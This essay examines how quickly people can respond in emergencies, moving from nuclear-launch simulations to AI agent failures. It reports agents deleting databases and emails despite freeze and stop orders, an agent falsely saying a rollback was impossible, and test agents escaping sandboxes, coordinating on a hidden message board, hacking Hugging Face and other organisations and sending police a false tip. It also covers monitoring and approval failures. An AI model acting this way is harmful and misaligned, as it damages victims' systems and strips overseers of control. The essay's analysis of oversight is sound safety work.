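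Some parts of the emergency would be familiar. Security teams regularly disconnect servers and cancel stolen passwords, and they can quickly see whether those steps worked. So they can reasonably trust their instincts about how to contain the problem, but not about what the agent is trying to do.

### A nuclear launch in virtual reality

No president has ever had to respond to a nuclear attack. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt used a virtual-reality simulation to study how people might behave in that situation. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations.

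In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) describes going through the simulation as a reporter. A siren interrupts a quiet moment in the Oval Office, and an officer leads the participant to a bunker. Sensors have detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at American missile silos, and an estimated two million Americans will die. A general says the United States will lose its land-based missiles in 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The participant receives three written options. The mildest would kill 5 to 15 million people, and the most severe 30 to 45 million.

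Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that about two thirds of participants in a simulation launched nuclear weapons, even when someone warned them that the alarm might be false. Weiner told Borger that some people seemed to choose an option just because they wanted the experience to end. The researchers concluded that a president is unlikely to weigh costs and benefits the way US nuclear policy assumes.

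The two-thirds figure doesn't measure the effect of time pressure alone, because the researchers didn't compare these participants with others who had hours to think. The sirens, the officers' urging and the choice of options could all have pushed people towards launching. The participants also knew that nobody would really die. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can look for these influences.

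The options listed affect what people choose. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was one of the written choices, as Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports. Most of those who switched had otherwise picked the strike with the fewest deaths. A president can always refuse to launch but may not think of it under stress.

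Another team, including the psychologist Paul Slovic and the former nuclear adviser Daniel Post, asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. When the choices included one strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and another that would kill two million, some people who had previously rejected a strike chose the smaller one, which looked moderate next to the larger. Post pointed out that the same effect can influence which razor or television people buy.

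### Whether machines should decide instead

The Vincennes case seems to offer only limited support for handing such decisions to machines. Aegis had the altitude right, was not affected by fear and never recorded the code that made the crew think of an F-14. Fogarty's inquiry said that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system for information. But Aegis couldn't tell what type of aircraft it was tracking and wasn't designed to. In 1979 and 1983 the warning systems themselves were wrong, and a machine that launched automatically on their data could have started a nuclear war.

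Language models can draw on more background knowledge than those systems could, and might notice that an attack with five missiles makes little sense. Researchers have therefore begun testing them in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. The models played 21 games, with more than 300 turns in all, and chose actions from a scale that ran from complete surrender (−95) through a return to the starting position (0) to all-out nuclear war (1,000).

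All three models made nuclear threats. They were often willing to use smaller, battlefield nuclear weapons, but rarely went as far as all-out war. None of them chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Common Dreams quotes Payne as finding "little sense of horror or revulsion" in the models' reasoning about nuclear war, though he had reminded them of its consequences.

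According to skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, the only difference between the two conditions was whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in the open-ended games but escalated much further when it had a deadline. In two of the deadline games, it chose very high rungs of the escalation ladder, and a random event that simulated accidents turned both choices into all-out war.

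The models could reason for as long as usual on each turn, even when the game had a deadline, so GPT-5.2 was probably responding to the prospect of running out of chances to win, not to a lack of time to think. A fast computer can save a president minutes, but that doesn't help if the model running on it escalates because the game is about to end.

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams. The models answered the same questions in simulated teams. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises the result as broad agreement overall, though the models' responses could be more aggressive and could change significantly with the scenario. Those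 models are several generations old. The newer paper looks at whether cultural associations in a language such as Japanese can make models more restrained. If they can, a model's advice may depend on the language of the question, much as people's choices depend on the list of options they are given.

These experiments undermine the idea that replacing the person with a machine removes the bias, but they don't show that machines would do worse than people in a real crisis, since nobody has data from one. Keeping both has problems too, and the European Leadership Network (2026) warns that AI advice can introduce new kinds of bias into a leader's own reasoning.

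It makes sense to give software more freedom to prevent a strike than to start one. On the Vincennes, a program could have displayed a large warning that the plane the crew thought was diving was climbing, or required them to resolve the contradiction before firing. If the plane had been an attacking fighter, a mistaken objection could have led to deaths, so the crew would have needed a way to override it. Mistakenly halting an AI agent in an office usually does much less harm, and software can stop the agent without waiting for anyone.

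### Practice, prior rules and more time

Rehearsal is the most direct way to give people some of the experience they lack. Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any US president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill for a nuclear attack, Borger reports. Other presidents sometimes joined tabletop discussions but more often sent someone else. For AI emergencies, exercises such as the one run by RAND, a research institute, are a start. Hawaii's experience suggests that drills should cover the whole response, including how to reverse a mistake. Drills also need to vary, because a crew that always practises against real attackers may learn to see an attacker every time.

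TADMUS researchers led by Marvin Cohen taught officers to ask three questions before reconsidering a decision. Is there time? Are the stakes high? Is anything about the situation unfamiliar? If any answer is no, they should act on their first judgment. If all three are yes, they should look for evidence that doesn't fit and imagine how they could be wrong. The questions take only seconds, and with them officers don't waste time reconsidering decisions that are routine or too urgent to review.

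People can also settle many matters before an emergency. Hawaii's emergency management agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a way to cancel one. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. They also recommend checklists and independent challenges. Changing the page would take none of the president's time, but an independent challenge would take some, so it would work only if someone prepared it in advance or if the deadline were longer.

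The nuclear deadline is partly a result of policy. Russian missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the United States keeps the option of launching its own land-based missiles before they are destroyed, which leaves the president only a few minutes to decide. Supporters of this option argue that it discourages an enemy from attacking the silos. But American submarines could still retaliate after the silos were gone, so a president prepared to lose them could wait to see whether any missiles landed. Borger did something like this in the simulation, ordering a strike only once the attack had proved real.

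Companies that run AI agents can give themselves more time with much less disruption. They can delay an agent's payments, or cut off its internet access while leaving its logs intact. Staff can then act on a weak suspicion without first deciding whether the agent has gone wrong. Companies should test these options before depending on them, because an engineer who doesn't know what a pause will break may hesitate to use it.

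## Approving and stopping AI agents

Anyone who uses an AI agent at work is likely to encounter approval requests, which put the user in the loop, and stop commands, which put the user on the loop. Both safeguards have failed. In three cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted data despite instructions meant to prevent it, and the user publicly described what had happened.

### Three deletions

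In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on over 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

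Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was over. In a reply quoted by Fortune (2025), the agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". The agent also wrongly said that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin posted on 18 July that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases.

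If the deletion really took seconds, Lemkin couldn't have interrupted it. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, and the software didn't enforce it. SaaStr also hadn't realised that the test and live versions of its app shared a database. Replit began separating the two that weekend.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a home computer and controlled from her phone, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. It started deleting them. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, according to messages reproduced in Willison (2026). She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the computer, and the deletions ended only when she killed every process on it, according to a message from her in IBTimes UK's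 *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and knew what to do, so machine speed wasn't the main cause. Her response failed because the stop command had no effect. A message to an agent is usually just more text for the model to read. It may wait in a queue while the agent finishes what it is doing, or the model may read it and carry on. A control on her phone that shut down the program itself could have saved many of the emails.

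Yue said her inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, and her instruction to wait got lost. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. It's unclear whether she got the emails back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200 as irreversibly deleted, but the commands in her screenshots refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

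The fastest deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. Cursor tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

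Nobody could have understood and stopped the deletion in that time, but the disruption that followed on Saturday was an organisational failure, because there was much more time to restore the data. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and the rental companies' next customers didn't arrive until Saturday morning. If Railway had restored the data overnight, their bookings would have been there. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

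Railway already let customers undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but only if the deletion was made through its website. Deletions made through the API, which programs use, were immediate. When another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were permanent. PocketOS still got its data back. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab attributes the recovery to disaster backups that the company also keeps elsewhere, and says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

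The Replit and Cursor agents both wrote apologetic explanations afterwards, which reporters quoted widely, but these are weak evidence of what went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and Replit's agent was wrong about something as simple as whether a rollback existed.

### Late and ignored interventions

Wang, Xiao and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger set of failures. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents for known agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each candidate against its news reports and dropped 255, mostly because the system wasn't an agent, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

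The researchers sorted these incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could count under more than one. They also separated low autonomy, where a person takes part in each step, from high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead. The low-autonomy group includes many ordinary chatbots.

| Failure | All 695 incidents | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention: the problem is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
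| Intervention or handoff failure: someone tries to stop the system or take over, and it doesn't work | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

Running out of time was therefore mostly a problem with more autonomous agents, while failed attempts to regain control were about equally common in the high- and low-autonomy groups. In the low-autonomy cases, the system typically received the user's objection but carried on. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it continued making sexual advances after they had rejected them. The high-autonomy cases include Yue's inbox and an Australian telecoms company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

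We can't tell from these counts how often people fail to stop an agent, because successful stops rarely make the news. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed over 200 in all. And the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the difference between the groups may come from changes in the products or in what journalists report.

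Wang, Xiao and colleagues also found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, by using a second device or asking an administrator. In one case, the police entered a man's flat and unplugged an Amazon Alexa that was playing loud music at 2 a.m. A stop command should therefore go to the software that runs the agent, which can stop the agent whatever the model is doing.

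### What reviewers miss

Approval requests spare people from having to react in time to stop an agent, but users nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted by Resilient Cyber, was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests. Finding out whether reviewers are paying attention requires counting how many dangerous requests they catch.

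In a test by Anthropic, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to a summary by the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start. They may not have read the commands, or may not have recognized the danger. Rest breaks would help only with the decline.

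People were much more likely to reject plans, in which an agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Claude Code users rejected 39% of them. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests by reflex. That seems plausible, although people can also reject a plan because they've thought of something better, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

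Checking finished work is hard too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, using a Microsoft web-browsing agent. In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could watch the agent, edit its plan and read a log of each step. Many found the log long and repetitive.

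The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, so a clearer display could do harm. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

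### Whether oversight wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while checking an agent that produces text faster than anyone can read it, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but lead to the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, which gives users more reason to rely on the agent.

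They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train models on people's reactions to them. If users approve bad actions without looking, and those approvals become training data, later models may learn that the actions were fine.

The short-term part of this argument is well supported, including by the drop in Anthropic's test from 17% to 5%. The long-term part is less certain. Much of the evidence that people lose skills comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot, and a decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep. The remedies differ, since tired reviewers need shorter shifts, while reviewers who have lost their skills need to do some of the work themselves.

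Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. They also want agents to slow users down at important moments and help them catch up on what has happened. All of this takes time that companies hoped to save by using agents. Mitchell and colleagues still want to keep human oversight, because nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

### Four remedies and their costs

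Asking less often is the obvious way to reduce fatigue. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and only three involve something irreversible, a user who was asked about only those three could spend several minutes on each. Deciding which three is difficult. In its written explanation, the PocketOS agent claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent that makes this mistake won't ask for permission, so the service that holds the data should decide when to require it. Crane wants destructive actions to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. But many companies run scripts that routinely delete things overnight, and these would have to wait until someone was awake to confirm them.

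A required approval can also fail if the agent has a person's authority. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

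Undo functions let people reverse an action even if they notice it late. Railway now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). At PocketOS, this would have given people two days instead of nine seconds to save the database, and Crane needed ten minutes to raise the alarm. The company pays for two more days of storage, and data that somebody urgently wants gone stays around longer. An undo also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

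Undo works best for deletions inside a single service. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. These figures show that restoring an earlier state is of little use if the agent then makes the same mistake. The agent may even repeat something it already did in the outside world, such as a payment. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the figures don't show how often people can recover lost data.

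Narrow permissions prevent the harm in the first place. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands its task. Replit's separation of test and live data works this way. PocketOS had wanted its token only for changing web addresses, so a token limited to that would have worked the same way. Railway replied that it already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but conceded its setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. People tend to grant broad access because it is easier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, since someone must configure each new ability. Some tasks also need dangerous permissions. An agent that tidies an inbox could do most of its work with permission only to archive, but an agent that manages databases will sometimes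 have to delete one.

Automated reviewers replace the person who clicks "approve" with software that checks each command. In Anthropic's test, its reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and didn't get worse in long sessions. Business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have switched first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

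The automated reviewer still missed 116 dangerous commands. It can also block commands the user wants. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports one customer's analysis, in which about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though that figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. If the reviewer blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands, and by then the user may be out of practice at reviewing them.

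Asking people to check everything the software lets through would add little. If they caught 13.6% of the 116 missed commands, that would be about 16 more, and all the interruptions would return. They might catch more if the software makes different mistakes from theirs, or fewer if the remaining commands are the hardest to recognise.

For most companies, it therefore makes sense to start with narrow permissions and a way to undo the agent's actions, neither of which depends on someone paying attention. An automated reviewer can then handle routine commands. A reviewer that misses one dangerous command in nine is tolerable if someone can reverse the damage the next day, but not if the missed command destroys the only copy of a database.

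### When to ask a person

Some decisions depend on what the user wants, which software can't always determine. A program can detect that a command deletes email, but only Yue knew which emails mattered to her. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer often changed as they worked with the agent. For this reason, they expect human review to remain important even as models improve. Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

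The poor results with individual commands are a reason to ask people about plans and consequences instead. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and users do reject plans. A request to approve an irreversible action should state in plain language what will be lost, who uses it and whether anyone can recover it. Crane would almost certainly have refused a request to delete the live customer database. But the agent's actual command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and a busy developer might well have approved it if it had been the fiftieth request of the day.

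## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

Lemkin, Yue and Crane were each using a single agent and soon saw what it had done. AI companies also test agents by the thousand, without anyone monitoring each one. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real organisations.

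### From a June alert to a July breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in supposedly isolated environments, without the safeguards used in its products, to measure everything the models could do. Most of the agents involved used an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat.

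Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. All are in UTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the test and let the test continue. |
| 4 July, late | An internal service that the agents are overloading goes down. |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Staff restoring the service find signs of tampering and open a security incident. |
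| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt version of the service comes online. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have administrator access to Hugging Face systems. |
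| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the test completely. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the whole family of experimental models. |
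| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a copy it had missed. |

OpenAI saw warning signs before the June alert. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which it was supposed to do.

In June, staff did investigate, correctly tracing the activity to the test and seeing that the agents were using an internal service to communicate. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Because the test asked agents to hack, an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that everything was working.

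When the same service went down a week later, the staff worked quickly, on a holiday weekend, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after they opened the security incident. They also fixed the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to the software's manufacturer. The new limits held at first, rejecting three attempts to reach the internet on 6 July.

These steps treated the problem as a technical fault. They would have been enough for most faults, because most faulty systems don't try to get around a fix. OpenAI restarted the tests without changing what the agents were trying to do, and the agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild. The people leading incident response didn't yet know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen it.

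### Thirteen hours on a weekend

The fastest part of the incident was at Hugging Face. Agents ran their first command on one of its servers on Saturday afternoon and had administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers that run its services) within 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's reconstruction, gives 7,677 actions for that Saturday, or about five a minute.

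Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack. According to noze, nobody combined the alerts or raised their priority, so the staff didn't see the full extent of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the eventual detection to software that uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise. The agents' last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, nearly 58 hours after they first obtained confidential data and after the company had cut their access.

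Thirteen hours is a long time compared with Knight's 45 minutes. A security engineer who noticed the first leak at 04:38 on Saturday would have had over 11 hours before the agents ran a command, and up to 13 more before they gained administrator access. By that standard, Hugging Face's slow response was mainly a failure of attention, but many companies don't have a security engineer at work all weekend. A team that expects to investigate a strange alert on Monday morning is relying on the human-speed response assumption, and in this case the most important time to act had passed by early Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

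AI also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. Finding one during an attack would delay the response further.

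Cutting the agents' access may not have been what ended most of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that many of the agents, including every one METR had identified as a central coordinator of the attack, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, doesn't know why they stopped. If the test had reached a time limit, then a setting that nobody had chosen for that purpose helped end the attack.

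Hugging Face undid much of the damage by rebuilding the affected servers and replacing stolen credentials, and it found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. But the agents had downloaded private code and data and posted some of the data publicly, and nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

### Four delays at OpenAI

OpenAI was slow at several points, for different reasons.

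| Delay | Length | What staff were doing |
|---|---|---|
| From the June alert to the security incident (27 June to 5 July) | 8 days | They had investigated and let the test continue. |
| From renewed internet access to the next alert (8 to 19 July) | 11 days 12 hours | They hadn't noticed. |
| From that alert to the first stopped tests (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes | They were investigating. |
| From the first stopped tests to the missed copy (19 to 29 July) | about 10 days | They were finding and shutting down everything that used the models. |

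The second delay did the most harm to Hugging Face. The agents had been back on the internet for about 76 hours before they obtained anything confidential from the company. That was OpenAI's decision window for preventing the break-in, and it was long enough for people to act. If the staff had taken five and a half hours to respond, as they did on 19 July, an alert at any time in the first 70 hours would have come in time.

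Reacting faster to the alert would have made almost no difference, because 98% of the time between the agents' return to the internet and when the first tests were stopped had passed before the alert came. By then, Hugging Face had already ended the attack. The delay arose mainly because nobody at OpenAI was watching for the right thing, and machine speed explains very little of it.

OpenAI also overlooked a clue. On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly described an attack by a swarm of AI agents that appeared to run on security-research software. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs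 this from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI was running thousands of hacking agents, so it had good reason to check its own logs on 16 July, even though the description could have fitted many attackers and Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the agents.

Speed mattered more on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as the keys that programs use to log in to other systems. About an hour later they took full control of one of the underlying machines. As at Knight, the damage continued while the staff investigated, though five and a half hours isn't an unreasonable time to understand a strange alert. If OpenAI had paused the tests first, it would have lost some research time but probably kept the agents from reading the secrets.

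OpenAI gives two dates for the start of containment. Its event table lists staff stopping tests at 17:37 on 19 July, but its summary gives 20 July as the date of the first containment measures. The summary may refer only to the broader steps of the second day, when staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, cut network connections and blocked the test from running at all.

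The full shutdown took longer because OpenAI had to find everything that used the models. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the entire family. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down one more saved version that had seen little use. OpenAI evidently had no complete list of the copies, and a kill switch can halt only those it is connected to. The company is now developing tools to let staff find and stop tests across the company by task or agent type.

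### What outsiders could check

According to METR, about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because there were so many of them, the agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, more than 500 an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each would have needed over eight days without a break to read them all.

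But nobody needed to read all the messages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so a single message was enough to show that the isolation had failed. The volume of messages made the agents' activity hard to understand, but it should have made that activity easier to notice.

METR's own investigation shows how much longer it takes to understand an incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They couldn't read them all in that time, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found many mistakes in the analysis and couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it.

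OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to a period that ended on 13 July, six days before the alert. It could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. METR can therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did up to 13 July, but not its account of when staff received alerts or why they let the test continue. Much of what OpenAI admits is embarrassing, which makes it easier to believe, but OpenAI could still have left out worse mistakes.

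### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic found its incidents through a review, not an alert. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That day, staff found signs that some models had reached the internet during tests and stopped all the company's cybersecurity tests. By the next day, they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

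The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left internet access open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

The failure lasted three months and took a day to find once someone looked, so machine speed had little to do with it. Anthropic later estimated that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Someone checking the logs every few hours would have had a good chance of stopping a run before it finished. In all four runs against one company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and it kept going.

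One incident did leave only a short time to respond. A model published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's own security software removed it about an hour later. An engineer who learned of the upload after half an hour would have been too late to protect some of those systems. But the model had spent a long time trying to set up the accounts it needed, so someone watching the run could have intervened before the upload.

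Anthropic searched quickly so that it could tell the victims soon, and in its haste it missed a set of transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident among them, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted its strong claims about what the models believed. The victims didn't need the revised explanation to start repairing their systems, so it made sense to tell them first and finish the analysis later.

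The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had different problems with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an alarm triggered by internet access would have been useless. Someone had to judge what the model was doing online.

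A smaller case took even longer to reach the people it affected. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam. They had never forwarded it to investigators.

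Submitting a form takes a moment, so a person watching the model could easily have missed the chance to stop it. Anthropic could have prevented the tip by using copies of websites instead of live ones. It could also have withdrawn the tip at any time in the following weeks, before a detective wasted time on it, but it didn't know the tip existed. A legal deadline for reporting incidents wouldn't have solved this, because Anthropic couldn't have reported an incident it hadn't noticed.

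*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the cases themselves as much less severe than the break-ins. That seems fair, but the police avoided a false lead because the tip was marked as spam, not because Anthropic acted in time.

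These delays followed from how Anthropic organised its monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Such a review can easily miss a rare incident and happens too late to stop one.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI has since adopted a default to stop, meaning that an activity pauses unless someone shows within a set time that it is safe. Software now monitors models' written reasoning and actions during tests. OpenAI wants it to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

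On 27 June, someone at OpenAI needed a reason to stop the test, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. The rule also removes the temptation to take a few more minutes, which may have delayed the staff at Knight.

On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. It could have made an even bigger difference in June, when a pause on the 27th would have come two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even an hour between the first bad action and the pause would have been short compared with a 76-hour window. The rule wouldn't help much against a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

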